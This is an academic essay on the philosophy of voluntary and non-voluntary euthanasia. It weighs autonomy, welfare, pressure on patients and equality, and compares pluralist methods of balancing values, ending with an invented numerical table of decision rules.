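Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, answered earlier versions of this argument in 1998. He said that a patient's choice and her condition are both necessary to justify euthanasia, and that neither is enough alone. He compared this to a rule that someone may destroy a painting Dworkin owns only if Dworkin gives permission and it isn't a great work of art. The painting's mediocrity would not justify destroying it without permission, but that is no objection to the rule.

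Keown replies that Dworkin merely asserts that both conditions are necessary. He also thinks the comparison fails, because destroying someone else's painting does the owner no good, whereas euthanasia is meant to benefit the patient. Permission may be unnecessary when destroying property does benefit an absent owner, as when a neighbour knocks down a burning garden shed to save the owner's house. And doctors, unlike neighbours, have a duty to benefit their patients.

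The shed example is a good answer to the painting example, but it works because everyone knows what the owner would say. Suppose the neighbour instead sells the absent man's house because the man is lonely there and would be happier in town. Even if the neighbour is correct, he was not entitled to sell it. A benefit can therefore replace permission in only some cases, and Keown needs to show that euthanasia is more like knocking down the shed than selling the house.

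In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Logical Slippery Slope Argument*, Lillehammer (2003) accuses Keown of either a logical confusion or a misunderstanding of why autonomy is valuable. He holds that the patient's request and the benefit of death are "individually necessary, and jointly sufficient" to justify euthanasia. It therefore doesn't follow that the benefit alone would justify it for patients who cannot make a request.

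Jones (2011), in *Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?*, restates the argument to avoid this objection. He grants that a doctor need not treat the twins identically, and that Keown was wrong to describe the request as merely triggering the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who thinks euthanasia is justified when a patient both chooses it and benefits from it accepts that death can be a benefit. Jones thinks such a doctor can't then rule out that death would benefit the second twin.

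That is true, but it shows only that the second twin might be better off dead, not that this justifies killing him. Jones fills the gap with the ordinary rules of medicine. Britain's General Medical Council advises doctors who have to decide for a patient without capacity to consult the people close to the patient and then choose what would be of overall benefit. If euthanasia is a legitimate medical option, Jones says, the same rule should cover it. His argument is therefore strongest against people who, like Sumner, regard assisted dying as a medical treatment, and weaker against Braun, who does not.

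The legal scholar Emily Jackson suggested that the law could treat assisted dying as a special case requiring an explicit request, because it involves another person in bringing about a death. Keown answers that every medical treatment involves another person. That seems a little unfair, since few treatments involve anyone in causing a death, but Jackson still has to explain why another person's involvement in a death makes a request essential.

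Robert Young offers such an explanation, arguing that patients have an interest in directing their own lives as well as medical interests. Keown replies that patients without capacity have no such interest. This is true of infants, but it is less clear for adults who once had capacity. Brandt describes a patient who, while competent, endured immense suffering to put off death. If she later lost capacity, ending her life to relieve her pain would go against what she had cared about most. But her example shows only that doctors must take a patient's earlier values into account. It doesn't show that they may end a patient's life only if she has requested it, and Keown already excludes patients who would probably refuse.

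In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Young adds that one can consistently accept voluntary euthanasia and reject non-voluntary euthanasia. People who hold this view usually think the patient's request matters most, while people who accept both are more likely to think her best interests do. Young is right that the view is consistent. But Keown also asks what justifies it, and saying that the request matters most mostly restates the view.

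### What a request might add

Pluralists can say that one consideration sometimes changes the force of another. De Haan used this idea to explain why a request to die counts only if the patient is suffering unbearably. The idea can also be applied in reverse, so that the benefit of death justifies killing only if the patient has asked to die. Consent often plays this role. It would be wrong to marry off a woman who can't consent, even if the marriage would make her happy. But examples like this show only that the force of a benefit can depend on consent. They don't explain why this should be true of death when it isn't true of kidney surgery.

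One explanation appeals to the right not to be killed, which Brock thinks people can waive. A patient who can't make a request can't waive it, so the benefit to her isn't enough to justify killing her. But people also have a right not to be cut open, and surgeons may still operate on an unconscious stranger. A defender of the joint view could reply that almost everyone would want the operation, and that it usually leaves the patient alive to make later decisions. Killing a patient rules out any later decisions, and people in the same pain disagree deeply about whether they would want to die.

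Another explanation treats the request as evidence. Daskal (2018), in *Support for Voluntary Euthanasia with No Logical Slippery Slope to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, argues that a doctor need only judge that a patient's request is within "boundaries of appropriate deference", not independently conclude that she would be better off dead. One reason to defer is that autonomy matters in itself. Another is that the patient probably knows best, so without her request a doctor might never have strong enough evidence that death would benefit her.

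Keown objects that the doctor still has to decide whether the request is reasonable, using the same facts he would use for a patient who can't ask. But the same illness can be much harder for one patient to live with than for another, and what a patient says is often the best evidence of how bad her life is for her. Keown argues more persuasively that doctors don't withhold pain relief from a patient who can't ask for it just because she might have religious objections to it. The likely answer is that hardly anyone objects to pain relief, and that a doctor who gives it by mistake can usually stop.

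These explanations make a good case for requiring a request from adults, but they are much less convincing for the newborn if her pain can't be relieved. She has no values that her death could betray, and the evidence that her remaining weeks hold nothing good for her may be about as strong as such evidence can be. If nobody else could waive her right not to be killed, the right would prolong her suffering without protecting anything she cares about. Defenders of the joint view who still think it would be wrong to end her life need a further reason, such as the danger of letting people decide that others' lives aren't worth living. Such decisions could easily reflect prejudice against disability rather than concern about suffering.

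If Marckmann and Hirsch are right that only the patient can say when death has become preferable, nobody else can make the "external judgement" of her interests that would justify non-voluntary euthanasia. But then a doctor can't make that judgement about a patient who asks to die either, so doctors can't use welfare to limit who qualifies for assisted dying. Marckmann and Hirsch accept this consequence, but it is incompatible with the joint view.

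*The Dialectic of Autonomy and Beneficence in the Standard Argument* goes further than Keown and asks why it would always be wrong to end the life of a competent patient who would be better off dead but refuses to die. It argues that if autonomy always overrides benefit, then benefit is irrelevant to whether killing is justified, and a request should be enough by itself. This doesn't follow. A tenant may always be entitled to keep the landlord's decorators out of her flat without being entitled to have it redecorated whenever she asks. Similarly, a patient's refusal can always rule out killing her even if her request is never enough to justify it.

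### Defenders who accept the conclusion

Many defenders of voluntary euthanasia agree with Keown that it can't be the only permissible kind. In 1977 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote that the argument "seems to glide disturbingly smoothly" towards killing some people who can't express a view, but he stood by it. Singer, Brock and Sumner also accept some non-voluntary euthanasia. Battin has defended it for newborns who can't survive and are in continuous pain. Young thinks non-voluntary euthanasia is occasionally justified but sees no need to legalize it. In 1996 Dutch appeal courts held that doctors had acted lawfully in ending the lives of severely disabled, suffering infants.

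For these people, the argument is no objection to voluntary euthanasia. Others find the conclusion so unacceptable that they would rather reject voluntary euthanasia, as Jones recommends for anyone who can't accept both. But Brandt points out that, on Keown's own assumptions, changing the law can't change what would benefit a patient. If death would be better for the newborn than her remaining weeks, that is true whether or not the law lets competent adults ask for help to die. Someone who wants to avoid the conclusion must therefore deny that death can benefit her, or explain why the benefit doesn't justify killing her.

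Keown himself can rely on the rule against intentional killing, which still lets doctors relieve a patient's pain and stop burdensome treatment. Many people who reject non-voluntary euthanasia also let doctors withdraw life support from patients who have never expressed a wish, because continuing it would do the patients no good. Unless they think only the burden of the treatment matters, they already accept that other people can sometimes judge when living longer no longer benefits a patient. They reject acting on that judgment by killing the patient, and to defend this they need to distinguish killing from letting die, or intending a death from foreseeing it.

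## Pressure, equality and effects on other people

A law that lets patients ask for help to die also affects patients who never ask. An ill woman who wants to live may start to wonder what her family expects of her, and a disabled man may feel that the state has passed judgment on lives like his. Someone who thinks only autonomy matters can treat these effects as threats to free choice and try to prevent them by checking each request carefully. This works if the problem is always that a person's choice isn't really her own, but some of the best-known arguments concern other problems.

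### Being alive by default

A new option can harm someone even if she would choose wisely and is free to decline it. Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, shows this by drawing on work by Gerald Dworkin and the economist Thomas Schelling. A night cashier is better off if he can't open the shop's safe, because being able to open it would make him worth robbing, even if he made no mistakes about when to open it. A dinner invitation can also be unwelcome, because the guest can no longer be absent without refusing. He may prefer going to refusing and still wish that nobody had asked him.

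Velleman thinks the option of euthanasia can harm patients much as the invitation harms the guest. Most people regard being alive as a fact about themselves, not something they have decided. Once the law offers a patient the choice, others will see her as living on because she chose to, and they may expect reasons. A sick person may find it hard to give reasons that others accept, because many people think little of a life of dependence and her relatives may be paying for her care or worn out by it. If she can't justify her choice, she may fear that they will stop treating her as someone worth reasoning with, when illness may have left her little to enjoy except other people's company. She might then sensibly choose to die, although she would have been best off without the choice.

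Velleman argues that offering patients the choice to die can harm them even if nobody coerces them. He expects some relatives to put pressure on patients, but a patient can be harmed without anyone saying a word, because she can guess what her relatives may be thinking. He assumes for the sake of argument that patients never make mistakes and that only those who would benefit from death choose it. Even then, the offer harms a woman who decides to live, because she now has to defend her decision. An assessor could find her competent, informed and free of threats, and she would still be worse off than before the offer. Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic, because he wants to keep other people from harming patients by offering the choice, not to save patients from their own bad choices.

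His argument is therefore mainly about patients' welfare, including their relationships. The law has given the woman an option and removed none that she could have chosen. A defender of autonomy could say that she has lost some control, since she can no longer live without explaining herself, but it seems more accurate to call this a burden.

Divorce gives some idea of how heavy this burden might be. Legal divorce makes staying married a choice, yet few couples have to explain why they are still together. Friends do ask a woman whose husband treats her badly why she stays, and Velleman could say that very ill patients are in a similar position. Even so, hardly anyone would forbid divorce to spare her the question. *‘Alive by default’* (2019), a critical study of Velleman's argument, describes the burden as having to justify one's existence to "epistemic peers", people equally well placed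 to judge. A patient's relatives may not be her peers here, because she knows far more than they do about what her life is like. That gives her a good answer, though they may not accept it.

In the revised version of *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman admits that some patients would be better off without the option of ending their lives by refusing treatment. He would still protect that option, because treating people against their will is a form of assault. He doesn't believe people have a comparable moral right to end their lives, so he thinks the harm of having such an option can count against a right to euthanasia.

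His conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He believes some patients are morally entitled to help. He would at most allow doctors to offer it, without requiring them to, because no rule could pick out the patients whom the offer would harm. He is sometimes tempted to think that the best policy would be "no policy at all", with doctors acting quietly while nobody enforces the rules against them. That would spare patients the burden of having a public option, but their chance of getting help would depend on finding a sympathetic doctor.

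### Having no acceptable alternative

Colburn (2013), in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, raises a different problem. He argues that most decisions to die, as things stand, make people's lives less autonomous. Following Serena Olsaretti, he holds that a person acts non-voluntarily if she does something because every alternative is unacceptable by an objective standard. For example, a man who hands his purse to a highwayman could have refused, but he pays only because he would otherwise be killed, so he still has a claim to the money. To live autonomously, Colburn thinks, people must be responsible for how their lives go, and they lack this responsibility for what they do non-voluntarily. He believes most people who ask to die are acting non-voluntarily, because they want to escape pain, dependence or distress that they rightly find unacceptable.

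If Colburn is right, the joint view seems contradictory. It requires an autonomous request from someone who is suffering unbearably and has no acceptable alternative, and he thinks the lack of an acceptable alternative undermines her autonomy. But a man who agrees to have a badly infected leg amputated because he would otherwise die also has no acceptable alternative, and his surgeon does nothing wrong by relying on his consent. Colburn's account seems better suited to deciding whether a person has a complaint about the situation she had to choose in. The highwayman's victim has such a complaint, and so does a patient who asks to die only because her town has no palliative care.

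Colburn would improve people's alternatives rather than prohibit assisted dying, because stopping them from acting on considered decisions would also reduce their autonomy. He gives the example of a man who joins the army because his family would otherwise starve. If the state guaranteed everyone an income, the man might still join, but for some other reason. Better pain relief and better support for disabled people could likewise give more patients an acceptable way to go on living. Colburn argues that better care strengthens the case for allowing assisted dying, whereas opponents of legalization often present palliative care as a substitute for it.

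Colburn also reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Velleman's about patients who want to live. Colburn (2019), in *The option of assisted dying is good for you*, addresses people who have no wish to die, and *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying* explains that having the option can let them pursue other things voluntarily. If a woman could ask for help to die, living on would be her own choice rather than something she had to do. Velleman regards the same change as a burden. Each may be right about different patients. The promise of help that enabled a German patient to go on living might have felt quite different to a woman with impatient relatives, and a general law can't easily give him the option without also giving it to her.

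Ole Hartling, a doctor and former chairman of the Danish Council of Ethics, questions whether anyone can really determine their own death. In *Euthanasia and assisted dying*, Hartling (2021) argues that the choice depends on an assessment of quality of life that lies outside the person's control, and that other people affect all important decisions. *The illusion of autonomy*, a campaign group's page, also quotes him as saying that autonomy over one's own death is "already halved", since a dying person can't choose to live. This doesn't show that dying people can't choose freely among the options they have left, such as whether to spend their last weeks at home. If other people's influence were enough to defeat self-determination, refusals of treatment and decisions to live on wouldn't be free either. Hartling's fear that a right to die could become a duty for the weakest patients is more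 persuasive, because it concerns one harmful kind of influence.

### What relational autonomy adds

Philosophers who write about relational autonomy agree with Hartling that nobody decides alone, but most don't conclude that autonomy is an illusion. They think relationships enable people to govern their own lives, and that people often need support to keep doing so. Some make only this causal claim, while others hold that relationships are part of what autonomy is.

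In *Relational autonomy*, Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans (2019) reviewed fifty articles that applied the concept to end-of-life care. The articles shared no definition of it. Many writers used the term mainly to criticise an individualistic view of autonomy, often a rather crude one, and said much less about what should replace it. Some supported assisted dying and others opposed it. The most widely supported proposal was shared decision-making, in which patients, relatives and staff discuss decisions over time. When the patient and the family disagreed, most writers still gave priority to the patient.

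Much of this clarifies autonomy without adding another value. Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans (2020), in *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics*, discuss a 45-year-old Belgian man with terminal liver disease, whom they call Mr. Philip. He asked for euthanasia, put the request on hold after a long talk with a priest, and renewed it on a day when he had a frightening bleed and a bitter argument with his sister. He was sometimes confused. When he was lucid, he would probably have passed a test of mental capacity, but the result wouldn't have shown which decision best reflected his values. Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues think autonomy comes in degrees and develops over time, so on their view his doctors would respect it by helping him work out what he wanted.

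Suppose the patient has made up his mind, and the staff ask him to wait another week so that his sister can make peace with him. They may be right to ask, but they are asking for her sake, out of care or solidarity, which means sharing burdens within a family or community. Calling their reason autonomy would hide the fact that they want him to give something up.

The literature uses the term in both ways. One model in the review gives the final decision to a team of professionals, and allows patients autonomy only as long as their decisions don't harm their overall welfare. This puts welfare above autonomy, whatever its defenders call it. Many of the articles also say that relational autonomy must be balanced with solidarity, compassion and responsibility, which implies that these values are separate from it. Symons, in *The principle of autonomy*, is more open about bringing in other values.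 He treats autonomy as one of several conditions of human flourishing and holds that autonomous choices should at least not violate basic goods, so even readers who disagree can see where he limits the patient's choice and why.

### Not wanting to be a burden

In *Is There a Duty to Die?*, Hardwig (1997) thought that a patient who asks to die so as not to burden her family might be responding to a real duty. He observed that many people assume anyone who feels such a duty must be a victim of "twisted moral reasoning or vicious social pressure". He blamed modern medicine and an individualistic culture for encouraging people to believe they have a right to live whatever the burden on their families and society.

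That assumption is too simple, although people who feel like a burden are often mistaken. Especially if they are depressed, they may overestimate the trouble they cause and underestimate how much their families want them to live. For example, an eighty-year-old woman may ask to die for the sake of her daughter, who has given up her job to nurse her. If the daughter would much rather have her mother than her job, the request rests on an error that an honest conversation may correct. But the mother may be right about the strain on her daughter. Her concern for her daughter is as much her own value as a wish to avoid pain would be, and it would be odd to count only selfish wishes as autonomous.

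It doesn't follow that she has a duty to die. If her daughter owes her this care, the daughter can't demand that she die to end it, and if the daughter is doing more than she owes, she can do less and let others take over. A defender of Hardwig could answer that he means a responsibility that nobody can claim from her. But even this is hard to apply beyond a person's reflection on her own life. *To Die or Not to Die*, a set of responses to Hardwig, includes a letter complaining that his essay began personally and then moved into the hazardous area of health and social policy. *Against a Duty To Die* (Jecker, 2014) recounts a 2008 interview in which the British philosopher Mary Warnock said that people with dementia had a duty to end their lives because they were wasting their families' lives and the health service's resources. A frightened patient could easily hear such a statement as a demand.

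The mother's situation differs from that of a soldier who gives his life for his comrades, though someone might admire her wish in the same way. The daughter's life is not in danger, and other people could share the work. The daughter may also not want her mother to make this sacrifice. Velleman notes that people often decline a favour by saying it would be too much to ask. A right to die would let the mother make the sacrifice without her daughter's agreement, so Velleman thinks it would imply that death is never too much to ask. The mother has a reason to listen to her daughter's wish, although it gives the daughter no authority over her mother's life.

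If the strain exists because the town provides only three hours of home help a week, the mother's wish can be free and generous and also a sign of injustice. An assessor concerned only with autonomy would approve her request and have nothing to add. Someone who also values solidarity can say that the town should first give the daughter more help.

Braun, who defends an autonomy-only rule, tries to address such cases by appealing to autonomy itself. After reports that disabled people in Canada had asked to die because of poverty, poor housing or lack of care, Braun argued in *Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice* that a request is not voluntary enough if it stems from suffering that the state has unjustly caused and could remedy. This would exclude some of the most troubling cases. But if the man with the infected leg needs the amputation because the state unjustly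 closed his clinic, his consent is no less valid, although he has a serious complaint. Schüklenk objects that people who would restrict access often assume, without showing it, that competent people who are poor, old or mentally ill should lose the choice.

Braun could reply that the state can no longer save the man's leg, but it can still find a woman a decent home, and she may then want to live. This is a strong reason to find her one, and perhaps to delay granting her request. But it rests on the life she could have and what the state owes her, and doesn't show that she is choosing any less freely than the man.

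### What the law implies about ill and disabled people

A law can also wrong people who feel no pressure. According to the expressivist objection, a law that offers help to die only to people with certain illnesses or disabilities expresses the view that lives like theirs are not worth living. Disability rights advocates have made a similar objection to prenatal testing, but Reed (2020), in *Expressivism at the beginning and end of life*, thinks it is stronger against assisted dying. A woman may have a prenatal test for many reasons, such as preparing to care for a disabled child, but people who ask for help to die almost always believe that their illness has made life not worth living, or soon will. Reed also imagines a law that offers such help only to the ugly or the unemployed, and hardly anyone would accept that this law merely gave them an extra choice.

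Supporters of existing laws often answer that each patient judges only her own life. In *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide*, Braun replies that everyone should then be free to act on that judgment. A law that allows only ill people to do so treats only their reasons for wanting to die as understandable.

The joint view can answer this objection better if it requires unbearable suffering rather than a particular diagnosis. If two women have the same disability and only one is in agony, she qualifies because of the agony, which implies nothing insulting about the other. This answer doesn't work for Oregon's law, which selects people by prognosis, and it is hard to reconcile with Sumner's requirement of a medical cause. A pluralist who drops that requirement avoids much of the objection. Braun could still object that prejudice about disability may affect judgments about whose suffering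 is bad enough.

Braun proposes testing only whether the request is autonomous, as the German constitutional court requires. The law would then take no position on which lives are worth living. She still expects most requests to come from ill or disabled people, but the state would not endorse their private judgments. To keep such views from influencing capacity assessments, the law would need one high standard for everyone.

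### Equality and protection

This is a good argument against medical criteria, but it doesn't rest on autonomy alone. After such a law passes, a disabled woman who wants to live can usually still do everything she could do before. Her complaint is that the state has treated her life as worth less than other people's. Such contempt can also undermine her autonomy, by wearing down her confidence until she feels that she ought to die, but it would be wrong even if she laughed it off. The best explanation seems to be that people have a claim to be treated as equals, whatever the effect on their choices.

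Braun's case for an autonomy-only rule therefore relies on equality as well as autonomy. That is consistent, since the autonomy-only view doesn't assume that autonomy is the only value. But equality can also count against the rule. Universal access would give everyone the same legal right, even though people would use it in very unequal circumstances. A rich man who is tired of life has many comfortable ways to go on living, while a disabled woman who can't get a carer may have none.

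Universal access would also extend Velleman's worry to old and lonely people who aren't ill. It might ease the burden on ill people a little, because the law would no longer single them out. But relatives may well wonder why a sick woman is still alive, even if they would never wonder that about her healthy husband. Braun claims only that a wider rule would avoid one kind of harm, not that it would do less harm overall, and she accepts that harm to others can justify limiting people's freedom.

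Protecting people who are worse off can also mean treating them unequally. On Braun's account of social injustice, officials would turn away a woman whose bad housing made her want to die and grant the same request from a wealthy man. Equality is a reason to give both the same rights, but also to take more care over the person society has treated worse. Someone could support such limits and still believe, as Davis and Mathison do, that a doctor who helps a competent patient die at her request does not also need to justify this by appeal to her welfare. To protect strangers, though, the limits would deny help to some patients whose requests nobody can fault, and those patients could fairly ask how great the danger is.

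## How several values can be weighed

Suppose a parliament requires a three-month wait for assisted dying, to protect patients who might be under pressure. A competent man with two months to live, whom nobody has pressured, therefore dies in the way he had hoped to avoid. His widow asks the lawmakers how they compared what he lost with the danger to other people. They answer that they weighed the two, but don't explain how.

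Critics of pluralism think this answer is either empty or misleading. If nothing measures both a man's control over his death and the safety of strangers, the lawmakers could just as well have decided the other way. If there is a common measure, such as the amount of suffering on each side, the lawmakers seem to care only about that, and they are really monists. A pluralist has to show that people can compare different values for good reasons without reducing them all to one.

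### Comparing without a common unit

The critics assume that people can compare things only if they can measure them in the same units. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two values are incommensurable if no unit measures both. Two options are incomparable if there is no positive truth about how they compare, such as that one is better or that they are equally good. Incommensurability doesn't imply incomparability, because people can rank things without units, as in a list of priorities. No unit measures both privacy and relief from pain, but a nurse should bring a patient in agony his injection even if she has to interrupt his phone call.

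This distinction weakens Finnis's argument for an absolute rule against killing, because the lack of a shared measure doesn't by itself rule out a ranking.

Bernard Williams thought that people can compare values without appealing to a common consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on value pluralism quotes him as calling the assumption that they need one "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". For example, people weigh a building's beauty against its cost, though beauty is not a kind of saving and the two are not examples of some third consideration.

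Chang thinks that comparisons need a respect in which one thing is better than another. Blum illustrates this view with two candidates for a job in a philosophy department. One is highly original but knows little about the history of the subject, while the other has no original ideas and knows slightly more history. The first is the better choice because she has more philosophical talent, which includes originality and a sense of history. Chang calls philosophical talent a covering value. Many covering values have no name, but "good care" might be a covering value in medicine, since it includes comfort, honesty and respect for a patient's wishes.

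A critic will say that good care is then the single value behind all the others. The best reply is that care is good partly because it brings comfort, and comfort doesn't get its value from contributing to good care. Blum thinks pluralism can survive in this form. A covering value helps to explain how values can be compared, but not which should count for more. As the Stanford article points out, a martini contains certain proportions of gin and vermouth by stipulation, and no stipulation could explain why honesty should count for more than comfort when a patient asks whether she is dying.

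Tucker distinguishes weak pluralism, on which several properties make things good, from strong pluralism, on which there are several kinds of goodness. Weak pluralists have less to explain than strong pluralists about how values can be weighed. They can say that comfort and honesty make a patient's last week good in the same sense, so they have no special reason to expect the two to be hard to compare.

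### When neither option is better

In some comparisons, neither option seems better and the two do not seem equal either. In *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), a patient has to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and she judges that neither would be less painful overall. Suppose the doctors can shorten the headache by a week. The shorter headache is clearly better than the longer one, so if the original options had been exactly equal, it would also be better than the week of severe pain. Yet she may reasonably still judge that neither is better. So the original options were not equal, even though neither was better.

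Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang chose an example about pain because a patient is the authority on what hurts her more, so it is hard to say that she merely lacks information.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Joseph Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that these are borderline cases. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, proposes that besides being better, worse or equally good, two things can be on a par, meaning that they differ in value but the difference favours neither.

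Chang's main argument for parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* summarizes, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from the bad one up to Michelangelo. She thinks one small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too, although neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning would seem to prove that removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time always leaves a heap.

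A doctor doesn't have to settle this dispute before helping a patient to choose. Many philosophers hold that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, and in these cases no alternative clearly is. Chang thinks justification requires more, because choosing between truly incomparable options would be "plumping", or choosing arbitrarily. But if the options are on a par, she thinks a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to stick to it. A dying woman could commit herself to a shorter time with a clear head rather than a longer time spent drowsy. Nobody else can make that commitment for her, which is a further reason to leave such choices to patients.

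Commitment helps much less when the conflict is between different people. The lawmakers' commitment to protecting strangers doesn't give the widow a reason to accept what happened to her husband. The Stanford article on value pluralism raises a similar objection to Raz, who thinks that people may simply choose when their reasons run out. That seems fine when choosing between a banana and a pear, but people expect to be able to defend a moral choice to those who lose by it.

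Inconsistent choices can also leave a patient worse off. A patient who may choose either of two plans of care could switch from the first to a slightly worse version of the second, then to a slightly worse version of the first. Each step would look reasonable, but she would end up worse off than she began. Broome suggests that people should stand by an earlier choice unless they are willing to disown it. Hospitals could follow the same rule. An ethics committee that decides a close case one way should decide similar cases the same way or admit that it now thinks the first decision was wrong. This doesn't make the first decision correct, but it helps prevent the committee from treating similar patients differently for no reason.

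### Practical judgment

Pluralists most often answer the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to what Aristotle called practical wisdom. Thomas Nagel, for example, holds that a person who has followed the arguments as far as they go may then decide without further justification and without being irrational. Good judgment of this kind is more evident in a series of decisions than in any principle the person could state. A palliative nurse may know when a family is ready to hear bad news without being able to say how she knows.

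The Stanford article objects that this can look like a magical kind of vision. Blum's objection is more precise. Suppose a wise doctor sees that one option is better. Blum asks in what respect it is better. Either she can name the respect, in which case she has a common standard after all, or it is unclear what she has seen.

People can have a real skill they can't explain, but there is usually an independent way to check it, as when a scan confirms a doctor's hunch about a tumour. There is no such check on a judgement that an old man's suffering was bad enough to justify helping him die. If two experienced doctors disagree about him, an appeal to wisdom doesn't show which of them is wise. Beauchamp accepts that rules can't always settle such questions, and says people have to take responsibility for how they apply principles to particular cases.

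### Conditions for overriding a principle

Beauchamp and Childress don't leave everything to intuition, however. They let a doctor override one principle for the sake of another only if she meets six conditions:

- She can give good reasons for acting on the principle she follows rather than the one she infringes.
- The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic chance of success.
- No morally better alternative is available.
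- She infringes the principle as little as the aim allows.
- She keeps the bad effects of the infringement as small as possible.
- She treats everyone affected impartially.

The dying man with infectious tuberculosis wants to spend his last weeks on an open ward. The danger to other patients is a good reason to refuse, and keeping him apart will probably protect them. But the staff must also ask whether a well-ventilated single room would let his friends visit safely, whether he needs to stay there once he is no longer infectious, and whether they would treat a hospital trustee the same way. A parliament that applied these conditions to its three-month wait would probably have found that a shorter wait could test a dying man's request just as well. The widow could then object that the wait was longer than necessary, and the lawmakers couldn't answer her just by saying that they had weighed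 the values.

The conditions are very good at exposing unnecessary harm but less helpful when the harm is unavoidable. Suppose the doctors want to keep the man with pneumonia on his ventilator for one more week against his will. They have a realistic chance of success, they have tried everything else, a week is the minimum, they will make him as comfortable as they can, and they would do the same for anyone. The decision then depends on whether thirty more years of life is a good enough reason to treat a competent man by force. Most people think it isn't, but the last five conditions don't explain why, and the first only restates the question.

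### Making principles more specific

The philosopher Henry Richardson thought weighing was too intuitive a method for people who have to solve moral problems together. He proposed that they make their principles more specific until they no longer conflict. For example, "respect patients' wishes" conflicts with "protect other people from infection" in the case of the man with tuberculosis. A hospital could replace the first principle with "respect a patient's wishes about where he spends his last weeks, unless he would expose others to a serious infection". This removes the conflict, and nobody has to assign weights to the principles. The narrower principle must still be recognizable as a version of the original and fit with people's other beliefs.

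Patients benefit from narrower principles because a hospital can publish them in advance, and anyone can then look for cases in which they give bad results.

But people can make the same principle more specific in incompatible ways. Most start with the principle that doctors must not kill their patients. Davis and Mathison would add "unless the patient autonomously asks", and Brock would also require that death benefit her. Keown would instead forbid only intentional killing, so doctors could still give pain relief that shortens life. Each version removes the conflict and fits well with its author's other beliefs. Richardson's method therefore helps people state their disagreement clearly, but it may not settle it. Beauchamp and Childress also use specification, but they warn that it can be arbitrary or biased and doesn't always remove the need to balance principles.

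*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) makes the broader criticism that people can't specify or balance principles without some theory of what is good and bad for human beings, and that Beauchamp and Childress don't provide one. This seems right about the welfare condition, since nobody can say whether death would benefit a patient without some idea of what makes a life good. Still, Finnis and hedonists both have theories of the good, and they reach opposite conclusions about assisted dying. Adopting such a theory would make the weighing less mysterious, but it would satisfy only people who already accepted it.

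### Moral craftsmanship

*Moral craft* (Parker, 2025) focuses more on what health workers do before and after someone has to choose in a dilemma than on the moment of choice, which philosophers tend to discuss. In Parker's example, a young woman, Rachel, wants a genetic test because her mother died of breast cancer. Her identical twin, Michelle, doesn't want to know her own risk, but a test on Rachel would reveal it. A skilled counsellor would talk to each sister separately, help them talk to each other and give them time. Parker calls this moral craftsmanship and says it often leads people to a solution both can accept, so nobody has to decide whose interest matters more.

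Discussion sometimes fails to resolve a disagreement. In another of Parker's invented cases, a very premature baby called Layla has had a brain haemorrhage and depends on a ventilator. Her father believes that all life is sacred, and her mother thinks it would be kinder to let her die. They may still disagree after every conversation. Parker asks whether deciding between such values can be anything more than plumping for one of them, and he answers with examples of people who decide thoughtfully. One is a religious woman who believes abortion is wrong but ends a pregnancy because she couldn't care properly for a second severely disabled child. She has some regrets but still thinks she chose rightly.

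His other example is a proposal by Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu, responding to the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby with a rare genetic disease. Charlie's parents wanted to take him to the United States for experimental treatment, and his hospital went to court to prevent it, although the clinical team was divided. Wilkinson and Savulescu would stop requiring a team to agree. They would let doctors provide or limit treatment, within the law, if at least one member of the team knew the facts, endorsed the decision after proper reflection and discussion, and was willing to take over the child's care.

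This rule would prevent one group of doctors from imposing its values on a family when other competent doctors disagree. But it would not resolve Layla's case. If one doctor is willing to continue ventilation and another to stop it, the rule permits both, and her parents still disagree. Parker's examples are good evidence that people can reason carefully about conflicting values, but they don't show that the reasons favour one answer, since an equally thoughtful woman might have continued the pregnancy.

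Parker's account is most helpful on what people owe each other after a decision. If the doctors stop Layla's ventilator, her father will need sympathy and practical support, and it would be wrong to treat his objection as a mistake that the decision corrected. Parker calls what is left over "moral residue". The lawmakers likewise owe the widow an honest explanation, even if a long wait was the best rule they could have made.

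### An invented example with numbers

Some simple invented numbers can illustrate what is wrong with adding up the considerations on each side, as the word "weighing" suggests doing. Let *r* be 1 if a patient autonomously asks to die, 0 if she lacks the capacity to choose, and −1 if she refuses to die. Let *b* be the benefit of death to her, which is negative if death would be a loss. The table applies four rules to four patients. The sum rule permits ending a patient's life if 5*r* + *b* is above zero. Under the lexical rule, the patient's choice is decisive if she has made one, and her welfare matters only if she can't choose.

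| Patient (*r*, *b*) | Autonomy-only rule | Joint rule | Sum rule | Lexical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, and death would benefit her (1, 8) | Permits | Permits | 13: permits | Permits |
| Asks, but death would be a loss (1, −4) | Permits | Forbids | 1: permits | Permits |
| Cannot choose, and death would benefit her (0, 8) | Forbids | Forbids | 8: permits | Permits |
| Refuses, though death would benefit her (−1, 8) | Forbids | Forbids | 3: permits | Forbids |

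Only the sum rule permits killing the last patient, who wants to live. Under this rule, her refusal counts as 5 against killing her, and the benefit of 8 outweighs it. Hardly any pluralist would accept this, so the rule must be flawed.

No single weight for choice can forbid both killing the woman who refuses and helping the second patient. Forbidding the killing requires a weight of at least 8, while forbidding the help, as the joint rule does, requires a weight of no more than 4. Changing the weight also makes no difference to the third patient, the kind Keown has in mind in his argument against the joint view, because she has made no choice to multiply.

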